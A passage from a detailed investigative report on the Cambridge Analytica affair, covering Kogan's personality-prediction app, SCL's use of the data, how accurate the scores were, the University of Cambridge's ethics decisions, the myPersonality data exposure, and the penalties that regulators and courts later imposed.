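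| Up to 87 million | Everyone whose data the app collected worldwide | Facebook's estimate |

The totals for app users are easy to reconcile. Kogan wrote in an email to his colleagues, published in The Outline's *Read the full Kogan email*, that the app kept its ID number when GSR took it over from his laboratory. A count based on that number would include the thousands of people in his earlier academic studies. Users outside the United States may account for most of the remaining difference.

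The app collected data on far more people than SCL received data on. It gathered information about users' friends in many countries, but SCL's contract covered only Americans. Facebook estimated that the app had collected data on at least a million people in Britain, though it put the number of British app users at 1,040 in one statement and 1,765 in another. Even by the higher count, that is more than 560 people for each British user, probably because many of these people were friends of users in America.

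At most 87 million people were affected, which is the relevant figure for judging the loss of privacy, but 30 million is more relevant for judging what Cambridge Analytica could do with the data.

### What Kogan took from the 2013 method

Kogan wrote that predicting personality from page Likes "became the foundation" of his work for SCL. His work differed from the 2013 research mainly in the purpose of the predictions. The 2013 researchers tested their model on people whose scores they already knew, whereas Kogan had no questionnaire answers from the friends and wanted the predictions themselves.

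Kogan confirmed that the mathematical approaches were similar, though not identical. "We didn't exactly use SVD," he wrote in an email quoted in The Conversation's *How Cambridge Analytica's Facebook targeting model really worked*. He said SVD can struggle when some users have many more Likes than others. He called GSR's technique "a multi-step co-occurrence approach" and said that he and Chancellor had developed it themselves. The name suggests that it started from how often the same people like the same two things, the kind of pattern that SVD also finds.

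He estimated that the predictions correlated at about 0.3 with people's measured scores on all five traits. He had a motive to play down the model's accuracy, but the figure is believable because it is close to the average in later research.

GSR is only suspected of copying the earlier model. According to The Conversation, Kosinski thought that Kogan and Chancellor might have reverse-engineered it. Kogan denied this and said that they had built all their models with their own data and software. GSR had little need to copy the model, because the 2013 paper explained the method and GSR had Likes and survey answers from about five times as many people.

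In July 2018 the ICO described Kogan's app as modelled on the Psychometrics Centre's work, but in its 2020 letter it wrote that his approach seemed to build on his own earlier work on Likes and personality scores. Both descriptions may be partly right, since Kogan told MPs that he had collaborated with Kosinski in 2013 and that his laboratory had used myPersonality data. These sources document a shared idea and a similar method, but not the transfer of a finished model from the 2013 researchers to SCL.

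Phillips wrote that SCL became interested after learning of the centre's research, and mentioned the claim that a computer could judge someone's personality better than their spouse could. But Youyou and colleagues did not publish that comparison until 2015, so it cannot have prompted SCL's first approach unless someone at the company had heard about it privately.

### From a Like to a voter profile

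With the regulators' accounts, a reader can follow one person through the process. Ruth, an invented voter, never took the survey, but one of her Facebook friends did.

1. The friend authorised the app, which collected Ruth's name, birth date, city and Likes.
2. Kogan's model used her Likes to estimate her personality and some of her political habits, such as how often she voted. He generally treated a personality score as reliable only if the person had at least 10 Likes.
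3. GSR looked for a voter in SCL's files with the same name, birth date and location.
4. SCL received a record that combined Ruth's scores with her voter ID, address and commercial data.
5. SCL's analysts used machine learning to produce more scores, for example for partisanship, and applied them to everyone in the database. Some of the scores concerned Likes such as "the Bible", "gay rights" and "National Rifle Association".
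6. They used the scores to find clusters of similar people whom a campaign could reach with the same advertisement.

Errors could accumulate. A wrong personality score in the second step would affect any later score based on it, and a wrong match in the third step would give Ruth's scores to another voter.

GSR's first deliveries, in late 2014, covered the 11 states in the contract. In early 2015 SCL paid £230,000 for data on the other 39 states, with fewer personality scores for each person. SCL also received data on who was friends with whom and which of about 500 pages each person liked. SCL had chosen these pages, which included those of politicians and celebrities.

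Kogan told MPs that SCL received very little raw Facebook data, and wrote that the 500 pages amounted to about 4% of each friend's Likes. Phillips found that SCL also obtained the more valuable Facebook data that Kogan had used to train his model, in April 2015. SCL could have used this data to build its own models without him. The ICO found evidence that SCL had discussed getting the training data for this purpose, which makes Phillips's account more convincing than Kogan's on this point.

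### Ripon, AggregateIQ and the American campaigns

In early 2014 SCL commissioned AggregateIQ, a small company in British Columbia, to build campaign software called Ripon. Campaign workers could use it to look up voters' profiles, plan which doors to knock on, see suggested talking points and record who supported their candidate, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of AggregateIQ Data Services Ltd* (2019). This was mostly ordinary campaign work, but the profiles included facts or guesses about people's religion, income and gun ownership as well as their personality scores.

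AggregateIQ also placed Facebook advertisements for SCL's clients. The ICO found that SCL paid Facebook about $270,000 for one of AggregateIQ's advertising accounts on 24 October 2014, less than two weeks before the midterm elections. AggregateIQ maintained that SCL was only a customer, but SCL's website listed an AggregateIQ telephone number under the name "SCL Canada".

AggregateIQ said it never received the raw Facebook data. But the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the provincial regulator found documents showing that AggregateIQ knew SCL was using Kogan's data and was "fully aware" that it was itself using voters' Big Five scores. These documents are the best evidence that the scores reached working campaigns. AggregateIQ's work for SCL covered several 2014 midterm races, a presidential primary campaign and a political action committee, which raises and spends money to influence elections.

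Emails that Wylie gave to Parliament point to one client, a political action committee run by John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the United Nations. In one email, SCL's project manager recalled a suggestion that Kogan could model part of the "Bolton issues testing" before all the survey data had arrived. Kogan told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that SCL had told him which states it needed but never who its clients were. The email shows that SCL planned to use GSR's survey results for Bolton's committee, but it doesn't show which voters saw an advertisement because of them.

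### What the people involved said

The participants disagree about who did what and whether the data were any use. For the two presidential campaigns, the evidence is mostly second-hand.

| Person or campaign | Account | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Wylie | The company targeted voters' "inner demons"; he refused to work with Kogan on learning that GSR was a private company | Kogan says that Wylie urged him to set up the company and later obtained its data for his own firm |
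| Nix | He told MPs that GSR had not supplied the company with data | He had signed the contract with GSR himself |
| Kogan | The scores were worthless for Facebook advertising | He had been blamed for the affair and gained from making it look harmless |
| Cruz campaign, 2016 | It used the data, as SCL admitted to Kogan, but was partly unhappy with the product | Kogan heard about its dissatisfaction from others |
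| Trump campaign, 2016 | Kogan thought it unlikely that the campaign used the data | He was no longer working with SCL by then |

Nix's denial is the easiest to reject, because the contract, the payments and the recovered files all contradict it. His private statements did too. According to Phillips, Nix and his companies told Kogan that their clients had given "very positive feedback", and they wanted more work from him. That conflicts with what Kogan later heard about the Cruz campaign, but the companies had reason to flatter him if they wanted another project.

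Wylie's account also has gaps. His own company, Eunoia, received a fuller copy of the data than SCL did, including all the page Likes of people in the United States. Kogan says Wylie promised other datasets in exchange but never delivered them.

Kogan was not always consistent either. Wylie told MPs that Facebook had restricted the app in the summer of 2014 because it was taking so much data. Kogan said in April 2018 that he had searched his records and found no record of this. But in his March email, published by The Outline, he had told colleagues that, if he remembered correctly, the app had reached Facebook's limit on data requests and paused briefly.

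The evidence about Trump's campaign is the weakest. While questioning Kogan, the committee's chair said the company had already admitted using data from the Cruz campaign in its work for Trump. In July 2018 the ICO wrote that SCL had used some of GSR's data to target voters in the presidential campaign. By 2020 the ICO wrote only that it suspected this. It also found signs that SCL had applied similar personality models to data from the Republican National Committee, which would not have required Kogan's records.

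### The Brexit referendum

The evidence is much clearer that GSR's data played no part in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The ICO concluded that the campaigns could not have used the data Kogan gave SCL, because it covered registered voters in the United States. Kogan told MPs the same thing. He and Nix had discussed political work in Britain, and the ICO found signs of a plan in 2014 to target British voters in the same way, but the plan did not go ahead.

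Suspicion arose partly because people on both sides had talked publicly about working together. In November 2015, a Cambridge Analytica director appeared at a press conference held by Leave.EU, one of the groups campaigning for Brexit. Leave.EU told the ICO that the two organisations had met four times and that the relationship ended when Leave.EU failed to become the official Leave campaign. The ICO later found that Cambridge Analytica had done limited work for the group, analysing membership data from the UK Independence Party.

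AggregateIQ also raised suspicion because it worked for SCL in America and for Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, in Britain. It created 2,529 Facebook advertisements for Vote Leave and directed 218 of them at people whose email addresses it had. Facebook believed that these addresses did not come from Kogan's app. The ICO found that AggregateIQ used Vote Leave's own data to have Facebook look for similar people, and it found no evidence that the company had passed data between Leave campaigns.

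The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that AggregateIQ lacked adequate consent to send the details of Vote Leave's supporters to Facebook. Those details came from people who had given them to a British campaign, not from Kogan's app.

### What the ICO found on the computers

The ICO's material included 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. Its investigators tried to work backwards from these to learn how SCL had processed personal data and whether someone else could do the same. They found that SCL's analysts had mostly downloaded free, widely used software such as "scikit", tried several standard kinds of model and kept whichever predicted most accurately, and they found no secret technology.

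The ICO reported that these models had some success with the people whose data SCL had used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone new. SCL's practice of trying many models could have made this overfitting worse. The ICO's warning was about SCL's models in general, so it may not apply to Kogan's estimate of 0.3. The ICO did not publish its own accuracy figure.

In internal messages, some SCL employees also questioned how reliable the processing was and worried that the company's leaders were making public claims that did not match it. These messages are useful evidence because their writers were not preparing a public defence.

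SCL's marketing claimed "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which the ICO thought might be an exaggeration. The claim can be checked against a partial list of the company's data from September 2015. The table shows the main datasets about individuals for which the list gives both the number of people and the number of data points per person.

| Data | Data points per person | People |
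|---|---|---|
| Voter files | About 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | About 500 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Facebook Likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Personality scores | 10 | 30 million |

At most 30 million people could appear in all five datasets, and each would have about 4,130 data points. The whole table adds up to about 405 billion data points, or roughly 1,760 for each of 230 million people. The marketing claim would require at least 1.15 trillion. SCL may have had other data that the ICO did not find, but meeting the claim would have required additional data amounting to almost twice the table's total.

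Facebook data made up about 4% of the total in the table. Most of what SCL knew about Americans came from data it could buy.

### Were the scores useless for advertising?

Kogan (2018), in *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan*, told a US Senate subcommittee that there was "almost no chance" the data could have helped a political campaign. At the same hearing he called the data "entirely ineffective", according to Benton's *Cambridge Analytica-linked academic spurns idea Facebook swayed election*. He argued that the scores were too inaccurate and that Facebook already offered advertisers something better.

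He explained to MPs how inaccurate his personality scores were by describing a model that predicted Americans' ages with the same accuracy. Guessing the average age for everyone would be off by about 19 years, and guessing at random by 27. The model would be off by 18 years, barely better than guessing the average, and would describe nearly everyone as middle-aged. Stretching its predictions to cover a realistic range of ages would raise the error to 22 years, which is worse than guessing the average.

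These figures follow from a correlation of 0.3. If ages have a standard deviation of 19 years, the best predictions have a typical error of 19 × √(1 − 0.3²), or about 18 years. Stretching the predictions until they vary as much as real ages raises the error to 19 × √(2 × (1 − 0.3)), or about 22 years. Kogan says that GSR stretched its scores this way before delivering them to SCL.

But stretching the scores does not change how they rank people, so a campaign that wanted the most extraverted 10% would select the same people before and after. Kogan was therefore wrong to tell his colleagues that using the scores could realistically only hurt a campaign. With a correlation of 0.3, the model would put only about 60% of people on the correct side of the median, but that is still better than the coin toss The Outline compared it to.

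Another of his estimates, that GSR was right about all five traits for 1% of people and wrong about all five for 6%, is also less damning than it sounds. If he had divided people into equal low, middle and high groups on each trait, a model with a correlation of 0.3 would produce similar results. It would choose the correct group about 42% of the time. If the five traits are independent, it would be right on all of them for 0.42⁵, or 1.3%, of people and wrong on all of them for 0.58⁵, or 6.6%. Random guessing would be right on all five for only 0.4% of people and wrong on all five for 13%.

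Kogan's argument about Facebook's own tools is stronger. He said that an advertiser who wanted to reach extraverts could pay 10,000 people to take a personality test and provide their email addresses. The advertiser could then give Facebook the addresses of the 2,000 most extraverted and ask it to find similar users. Facebook could search all its users and draw on much more than their page Likes, whereas SCL had scores for only about 15% of the population. Kogan told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that his own project had been worth "literally, nothing" for this purpose.

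This is a good reason to think that SCL spent its money badly if it only wanted to advertise on Facebook. But Kogan did not test whether Facebook's tool would find extraverts more accurately. SCL also combined the scores with names and addresses, which campaigns could use for canvassing, telephone calls and email. Facebook's advertising tools could not have given campaigns a personality profile of a person at a particular address.

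### How SCL and others deleted the data

Newspapers reported the data collection in December 2015, and Facebook then demanded that everyone involved delete the data and anything derived from them. In early 2016 SCL's staff ran keyword searches on its servers to find the files from GSR. Kogan says he deleted his copy in the first half of that year and that Facebook did not check. He doubted that an audit would have helped, because anyone acting in bad faith could hide a hard drive under a mattress.

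On 3 April 2017 Nix signed a certificate for Facebook stating that SCL had "permanently deleted and destroyed" all the data. The ICO found that around the same time SCL's employees were using computer scripts to remove more of it from linked databases and backups, including a database called "kogan_import" and data stored with Amazon's cloud service. The first clean-up had therefore missed much of the data, and SCL still held some of it throughout the 2016 election.

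SCL kept at least part of the dataset, perhaps through carelessness. This weakens one of Kogan's reasons for thinking that the Trump campaign did not use the data, though it does not show that anyone used it. He had assumed that SCL would not risk a lawsuit from Facebook by keeping a dataset that had disappointed an earlier client. Emails from the period show employees trying to work out whether they had deleted the data, and later disagreement over how well the deletion had worked.

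GSR had also given its American data to Eunoia, a set of predictions to the University of Toronto, and an anonymised version of the data to Kogan's own Cambridge laboratory. The ICO found data in personal Gmail accounts and on various servers, but could not always tell whether they came from Kogan's app. It recovered some extracts that appeared to be GSR's data at several stages of processing. It required the people it contacted to certify that they had deleted the data they held, so it again relied largely on their word. Phillips found that other individuals or organisations still had some of the data.

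Deleting the original records would not have removed everything SCL had learned from them. SCL could still have used a model that kept only general patterns from the records to score new people without any of Kogan's files. The Conversation compares a model to a smaller copy of a photograph, which survives after someone deletes the original. That comparison is slightly too strong, because a model of this kind cannot reproduce each person's full list of Likes.

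### The case that the harm was greater

The ICO's letter gave many people the impression that Cambridge Analytica had boasted about ordinary methods. The main arguments for taking its abilities more seriously date from 2018, before the ICO had finished examining the computers. David Carroll, an American professor who went to court to obtain the company's data about him, told The Outline that Kogan's scores were probably only a starting point. He suspected that SCL had improved its models throughout 2015 with data from Republican primary campaigns, including address books that the Cruz campaign's app had copied from supporters' phones.

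The ICO found that SCL planned to expand by gathering more Facebook data and repeating Kogan's survey itself, but it did not find a highly accurate model. The earlier calculations show that even if SCL had matched the best results in published research, it would have lost most of the benefit of tailoring messages to personality.

An article in The Conversation argued instead that Kogan's model was valuable because it picked up much more than personality. Models that predict personality about as well as his are usually far better at identifying people's party, race and gender. A group that SCL described as neurotic and low in openness might consist mainly of older Republican men with less education, and a campaign could find that group useful whatever SCL called it. This is plausible, but SCL already had voter files and consumer data. The value of the Likes depended on how much they added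 to those records, which the article did not measure.

Kosinski, who never worked for Cambridge Analytica, also believed that the technique worked. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that psychological targeting was "effective as a tool of digital mass persuasion". He based this on his advertising experiments with Matz, which do not show what SCL achieved.

The limits of the investigation are a better reason for caution. Several senior figures refused to be interviewed. SCL had been deleting data for two years before the ICO searched its offices, which happened 16 days after the ICO first demanded access. The investigators also concentrated on political uses of Kogan's data and set aside SCL's work for commercial clients. Their failure to trace the data to particular advertisements is therefore weak evidence that no campaign used the data. Their findings about SCL's methods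 are more secure because they rest on software and messages that the investigators recovered.

The harm does not depend entirely on whether the advertising worked. Millions of friends whose details the app collected had lost control of that information before the consultancy SCL sent any advertisements. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, wrote in November 2018 that "we may never know" whether campaigns had influenced people without their knowledge, but that several organisations had certainly compromised people's privacy. Her statement appears in *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018), a notice from the Society for Computers and Law, which is also known as SCL but has no connection with the consultancy.

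## What the university knew and what researchers owed

In June 2014, SCL told the University of Cambridge that it and Kogan had discussed how to predict personality from social media. The following year, a university ethics committee refused to let him use GSR's data for academic research. Neither event protected the people whose data GSR had collected, because the university treated GSR as a private business and SCL had received the first personality scores before the committee was involved. The owners of the myPersonality data also lost control of it, although myPersonality's users had given much clearer consent.

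### The complaint of 2014

John Rust, director of the Psychometrics Centre, complained to the university after SCL dropped the centre from the project. Kogan told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the complaint was about money. Rust believed Kogan would make $1 million while cutting the centre's share. An MP quoted an email in which Rust called the plan a "get rich quick" scheme. Kogan put this down to "paranoia" and said the contract, which paid only for collecting the data, proved Rust wrong.

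SCL wrote to the university's lawyers in Kogan's defence, and its letter described the idea of scoring people's personalities from their social media data. The university therefore knew the client and the method in the month GSR signed its contract. Judging by how Kogan and the MPs described them, the letters were about who had promised what to whom, but they still gave the university good reason to ask whose data GSR would collect and whether those people had agreed.

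The University of Cambridge allows its academics to own businesses but says they must show it that they do so in a personal capacity and without conflicts of interest. Kogan first registered GSR at his flat in Magdalene College. He told MPs that he had not sought approval for this and knew of no rule that required it. He did ask his head of department before accepting a position at St Petersburg University, where he says he gave some talks and a little advice.

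The university later obtained assurances from Kogan that he had used neither its facilities nor data from his academic research in his work for GSR. The University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre describes a further assurance that SCL had received none of the myPersonality data or models. In March 2018 the university said it had found nothing to contradict what Kogan had told it. But these assurances concerned what had passed from the university to the company, so they could not establish whether GSR had treated the people in its own data properly.

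### The ethics application of 2015

Kogan's reward for the first stage of the SCL project was the data, which he hoped to use in his academic work. In 2015 he applied to the university for ethical approval to use data on about 250,000 app users and 54 million of their friends.

He gave MPs an example of the research he had in mind, on whether kinder people are happier. He said kinder people were less happy on average in states such as New York but happier in states such as Utah. The difference seemed to depend on whether a kind person had kind friends. He could not study this with the national averages Facebook had given him for earlier studies, because he needed to know about individuals and the people around them.

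The committee refused, mainly over consent. The Guardian, which obtained the file under freedom of information law, reported that the committee thought Facebook's approach to consent fell well below the university's standards. Times Higher Education's *Cambridge response to Facebook data scandal 'inadequate'* (2018) quotes a university policy that required researchers to get "free and informed consent" from every participant unless the nature of the research or the participants made this impossible. By the application's figures, only about one in 217 of the people in the dataset had used the app. Even if asking 54 million friends was impossible, Kogan could have recruited a smaller group of friends who were all willing to take part.

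Kogan was applying again in December 2015 when Facebook demanded that he delete the data. That demand ended the application. *'Not approved'* (Cairns, 2019), a conference paper on the case, describes 126 pages of submissions, resubmissions and appendices.

Three years later, Kogan defended the use of friends' data to MPs by saying that the app could collect only what a user could already see, and only if the friend's settings allowed it. Facebook's permission screen also told the user that the app wanted friends' information. This is accurate, but it describes only the user's agreement, since someone who lets a friend see her Likes has not agreed that a laboratory may copy them.

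Kogan had recognised this kind of problem himself. In March 2015 he gave a public talk in Cambridge, which the student newspaper Varsity described in *Cambridge researcher revealed he had access to 'very sensitive, private' Facebook messages*. Asked whether he could build profiles from people's Google emails, he said that even if he could get them, there was still the question of whether people would "be ok" with it.

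### Why the refusal changed so little

GSR had collected the data in the summer of 2014 and delivered the last of the scores to SCL in early 2015. The committee could refuse only the academic use of the data and had no authority over the copies that SCL and Wylie's company already held.

Kogan told MPs that there was "no real mechanism" for a company to seek ethical approval for a commercial deal. He said an academic with a company would normally bring a finished dataset into the university through a data transfer agreement. A researcher could therefore collect data in a way the ethics committee would never have approved and ask for permission afterwards. A refusal at that point protects the university's research more than the people whose data was collected.

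The refusal may not have kept the data out of the university. Kogan told Parliament in written evidence that GSR had transferred an anonymised copy to his Cambridge laboratory, and the ICO later found evidence that data had been shared with the university. But Kogan also told MPs that he was still working through some of the issues with the university when he tried to bring the data in. His laboratory therefore probably held a copy it did not have permission to use.

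The university also learned from the application how many people GSR had collected data on. In its March 2018 account of these events, the university did not mention warning those people or telling the ICO.

### Kogan's defence

Kogan maintained that his academic research was properly approved and entirely separate from his work for SCL. The table compares his two collections with myPersonality.

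| Data | What users agreed to | Where it was kept | Who else received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kogan's laboratory app | Academic research | A server in his Cambridge laboratory | Nobody outside the laboratory, according to Kogan |
| GSR app | Terms that allowed GSR to sell the data | A server in Portland, Oregon | SCL, Wylie's company, a Toronto researcher and Kogan's laboratory |
| myPersonality | Academic research, with a separate choice about profile data | Private servers outside the university | About 280 registered researchers |

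The separate servers are a reasonable answer to the charge that he sold his laboratory's data. He also said that the laboratory had not collected names, so GSR could not have matched the laboratory's data to voters even if he had been willing to break his promise to participants.

However, the two projects shared an app and a researcher, Chancellor. Kogan had also used his Cambridge credentials when he asked Facebook to extend the app's access. He could benefit from his academic position without moving any academic data to GSR.

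Kogan's claim about ethics approval was too broad. He told Parliament in April 2018 that the university's ethics committees had approved "all" of his academic work, and he repeated this to a US Senate subcommittee in June, after the university had disclosed the refusal. The claim can be true only if it excludes research that he proposed but could not carry out.

Kogan says the university approved research using his laboratory app, which had 5,000 to 15,000 participants and also collected information about their friends. If each participant had about 200 friends, the app would have collected data on one to three million people, or fewer if many participants had friends in common. If his account is right, a Cambridge committee had accepted the collection of friends' data before another application failed because of it.

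Some of this research used private messages. Kogan told Varsity that between 1,000 and 2,000 people had explicitly agreed to share theirs for a study of how people express emotion, and that a university committee had approved the study. Facebook put the number of participants at about 1,500. Kogan told his audience in 2015 that it was "startling" that people authorised access to their messages. The people who had written to these participants had not agreed, and Facebook later warned users that the app might have collected messages they had sent.

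### How the university answered its critics

Bill Cooke, a professor of strategic management at the University of York, asked Cambridge to investigate Kogan after newspapers first reported the data collection in 2015. According to Times Higher Education, the university replied that the data gathering had not taken place at Cambridge and that Kogan had been involved through a private company. By then, Cambridge's ethics committee had refused an application to use the same data.

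Cooke pointed out that the university's policy covered research by its employees "outside the university and overseas". A spokesman replied that this meant only outside work that formed part of an employee's university duties. That reading is possible, since academics often do fieldwork elsewhere, but it does not fit Kogan's case very well, because he intended from the start to use the data in his university research.

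Cooke also compared Kogan to Andrew Wakefield, the doctor who falsely claimed a link between autism and vaccination and could not escape punishment by saying that he had acted privately. The comparison is imperfect because the General Medical Council can strike off a doctor wherever he works, whereas no such body licenses people to analyse Facebook data. If the university would not examine the ethics of Kogan's outside research before it began, probably no one else would.

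Facebook had also begun to criticise the university. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told the US Congress in April 2018 that the company had found a "whole programme" of Cambridge researchers doing similar work and was looking into legal action. The University of Cambridge replied that it would be surprised if he had only just learned of research its academics had been publishing since 2013. Two Facebook employees co-authored a 2015 study that Kogan led.

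The university was right that Facebook knew about the research. Facebook had sent Kogan country-level figures on friendships and emoticons in 2013, at first without a signed agreement, and it hired Chancellor in November 2015. Neither fact shows that Facebook knew about the sale to SCL. The university wrote to Facebook on 21 March 2018 to ask for its evidence against Kogan, and had received no response three weeks later.

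### How the myPersonality data got out

According to Stillwell and Kosinski, about 2.4 million myPersonality users donated their Facebook profiles, and each had to accept a consent statement and then confirm the choice in a Facebook window. Facebook's later figure of four million was its estimate of how many people had installed the app.

The project gave anonymised data to other academics for non-commercial research. About 280 people at nearly 150 institutions registered to use it, according to a New Scientist investigation that Varsity summarised. Sharing the data let other researchers check the published findings and study new questions, but it also meant that the data's security depended on everyone who had a password.

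One of them, a professor at an American university, put the login details in a file for students on GitHub, a website for sharing computer code, and carelessly left the file open to the public. The project told Newsweek that he worked at the University of Michigan and that it had discovered the problem on 28 April 2018 (*Facebook Data*). New Scientist found that the data had been vulnerable for four years and that anyone could find a working login with a single web search.

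Stillwell and Kosinski closed the account and said that the professor had clearly broken the project's terms, and that this was the only such case in nine years. But they could count only the cases they knew about, and had apparently missed this one for years, so there may have been others. The shared login made it very hard to tell who had used it. These reports describe an exposure and do not identify anyone who misused the data.

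Removing names offered limited protection, because the records could include age, gender, location and the text of status updates. If the 2.4 million people were spread evenly over 50 ages, two genders and 1,000 places, each of the 100,000 combinations would contain 24 people. Someone who knew a woman's age and home town, and remembered one distinctive thing she had posted, could probably pick out her record from the 24. They could then read her answers to a personality questionnaire, which she might never have shown her friends.

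The ICO was still examining this risk in November 2018. It wanted to know how well the project had anonymised the data and how likely it was that someone could identify everyone in it.

### Facebook's ban and Stillwell's reply

Facebook suspended myPersonality on 7 April 2018 and banned it permanently on 22 August. The project also stopped sharing its data with other academics that April. Stillwell and Kosinski said they stopped because vetting projects, answering enquiries and complying with regulations had become too much work for two people. This is believable for a project with 280 registered users, but it also gives reason to doubt that two people could ever have supervised so many.

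Stillwell called the ban "nonsensical" because nobody had used the app since July 2012 (Fleishman, 2018, *Facebook Bans Second App Ever Over Privacy Issues as Cambridge Analytica Fallout*). He said users had given all the necessary consents and Facebook could not name a term he had broken. He was right that banning a closed app could not recover data that other people had already copied. But users' consent to research does not answer Facebook's complaint that the project had protected the data poorly.

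He was less direct about the audit. He would not tell Fleishman whether he had refused one, but he told Varsity that he was willing to provide any information to which Facebook was "entitled under their terms of use". He may have thought that those terms did not entitle it to an audit.

Facebook also complained that myPersonality had shared data with companies, but Stillwell and Kosinski say they never shared any for a commercial purpose. Both statements could be true, because a company's employee could use the data for published research. Graepel, for example, worked for Microsoft when he co-wrote the 2013 study. Users might still have wanted to know that company employees would have access.

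The university's argument that it was not responsible for a private venture is stronger for myPersonality than for GSR, because Stillwell created the app before he came to Cambridge. Still, Cambridge benefited from the data without taking responsibility for its security. The Psychometrics Centre called the database a "priceless academic resource" on its website, and the university publicised the research based on it.

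### The audit of the Psychometrics Centre

The ICO audited the Psychometrics Centre and the university's wider arrangements for handling personal data, and made 42 recommendations. It decided that Cambridge was not a relevant "data controller" (the organisation that determines why and how personal data are used), so it did not consider enforcement action against the university. This supports the university's position that GSR was legally responsible for its own project, but does not settle whether the university should have asked more questions.

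The ICO found several weaknesses:

- The university's register of information left out research data, and this had been a deliberate choice.
- No single policy controlled access to data, and it was difficult to establish who had seen the personal data used in projects.
- Nobody had adequate oversight of students and researchers who used their own equipment.
- The data security policy was out of date, although the university was working on a replacement.

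The gap in the register is probably the most serious of these, because a university that keeps no central list of its research data will struggle to notice when some of it goes missing, or to check an assurance like Kogan's that academic data had stayed in his laboratory.

The audit judged the university by the data protection rules of 2018, four years after the SCL project. Kogan also did not belong to the centre, so the findings provide little information about his own laboratory. But the ICO did find a problem that applied to both the centre and his laboratory, which was that universities had well-established ways of reviewing research ethics but no similar structures that it could find for data protection. It also questioned whether the boundaries between academics' research and their companies were clear enough, since both could involve the same people, students, premises and datasets.

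### The argument over publishing the method

Stillwell and Kosinski defend their 2013 paper as a public service, pointing to its warning and to Facebook's later decision to make Likes private by default. They say Facebook's scientists and lawyers followed up with questions, and that policymakers in Europe and the United States took notice. In their view, the public was better off knowing what companies and governments could do.

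Critics see the same work as part of the cause. Gizmodo wrote that the myPersonality project "laid the groundwork" for the scandal. The ICO traced the origins of the targeting techniques to Cambridge academics. On this view, the researchers showed that the method worked, explained how to use it and hoped to profit from it, and a paragraph of warning did not make up for that.

Earlier studies, which the 2013 paper cited, had already predicted personality from Facebook profiles and music collections, and sexual orientation from friendship networks. Yet the University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre credits the paper with being the first to show that digital footprints predict psychological traits. The earlier studies cast doubt on that claim. They also support the defence that the paper only revealed what others could already do, which would be harder to argue if the paper had been first.

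Critics have a better case on commercial interest. The paper disclosed that Stillwell received revenue as the owner of myPersonality. Stillwell and Kosinski say startups approached them with product ideas and that they built some prototypes before deciding they preferred academic careers. The centre also offered a tool called Apply Magic Sauce, which let approved organisations submit people's Likes and receive predictions about them. The data company CubeYou said it had worked with the university from December 2013 to May 2015, according to Varsity's *Information watchdog questions University over political misuse of data*. The centre said CubeYou had only designed the interface for a website that used the centre's models.

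Stillwell and Kosinski had reasons to want people to believe that the method was powerful, as did anyone selling it to political campaigns. But a commercial interest does not make the warning insincere, and Stillwell did refuse to sell SCL the myPersonality data.

Withholding the method probably would not have stopped Kogan. He already had colleagues who knew it, and he told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that he had learned the machine learning he needed in a week. He thought the Psychometrics Centre had overpriced its models because it did not realise that data are "far more valuable". He had an interest in belittling the centre's contribution, but he did manage without its model.

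He most needed an app that could still collect friends' data and a client who would pay for the survey and supply voter records. The paper contained neither, and keeping the equations secret would not have stopped him from getting them.

The paper may have helped more by showing potential clients that the idea was worth paying for. The FTC and Kogan differ on whether the centre's research first attracted SCL, but both accounts could be true if the research drew SCL to Cambridge and the academics then proposed a specific project. In that case, both the publicity and the conversations that followed mattered.

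Those conversations are harder to defend than the paper. If Kogan's account is right, Stillwell and Kosinski were willing to let GSR run newly collected data through their model for a fee. The centre now requires organisations that use its tools to accept that nobody should have predictions made about them "without their prior informed consent". The plan Kogan describes would have broken that rule for millions of Facebook friends, about a year after the two researchers had warned of this danger. They say only that they turned him down, and that SCL never had access to their data, algorithms or expertise. Because the deal collapsed, that could be true even if they had been willing to take part.

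On their website, Kosinski and Stillwell still claim that psychological targeting works, and quote their own warning that someone might use it to exploit "weaknesses" in a person's character. The experiments provide weaker evidence that it persuades people than the website suggests. Their original privacy warning doesn't depend on whether targeting works, because a prediction about someone's sexuality can do harm even if no advertisement changes anyone's mind.

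## What regulators and courts decided

By October 2026, penalties and settlements against Facebook and its parent company, Meta, came to about $31 billion. One New Mexico judgment accounts for $25 billion of that, and Meta plans to appeal. Kogan, Nix and Cambridge Analytica, who collected and used the data, paid almost nothing. No regulator or court had to decide whether the data changed anyone's vote.

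| Body | Date | Defendant | Legal ground | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | October 2018 | Facebook | Unfair and insecure handling of personal data | £500,000 |
| English magistrates' court | January 2019 | SCL Elections | Disobeying an ICO notice | £15,000, plus costs |
| FTC | July 2019 | Facebook | Breaking its 2012 settlement; deception | $5 billion |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | July 2019 | Facebook | Misleading investors | $100 million |
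| FTC | Late 2019 | Kogan, Nix and Cambridge Analytica | Deceiving app users | None; order to delete data and models |
| UK Insolvency Service | September 2020 | Nix | Unfit conduct as a director | None; seven-year ban |
| Federal court in California | Agreed December 2022 | Meta | Users' privacy claims | $725 million |
| Delaware Court of Chancery | Agreed July 2025 | Meta's directors and officers | Breach of duty to the company | $190 million |
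| 46 states and two territories | August 2026 | Meta | State claims over Cambridge Analytica | $459.3 million |
| New Mexico district court | October 2026 | Meta | Unfair and deceptive trade practices | $25 billion |

### Whether Facebook handled the data lawfully

The ICO found that Facebook had processed personal data unfairly and failed to keep it secure. Facebook had let developers collect people's data through the friend permission without clear enough consent, and had done too little to check what developers did with it. The £500,000 fine was the largest the law then allowed, and equalled about six minutes of Facebook's revenue in 2018.

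The ICO fined Facebook for putting British people's information at risk, whether or not SCL or anyone else misused it. Facebook appealed, then dropped the appeal in October 2019 and paid without admitting liability, so no tribunal ruled on the ICO's findings.

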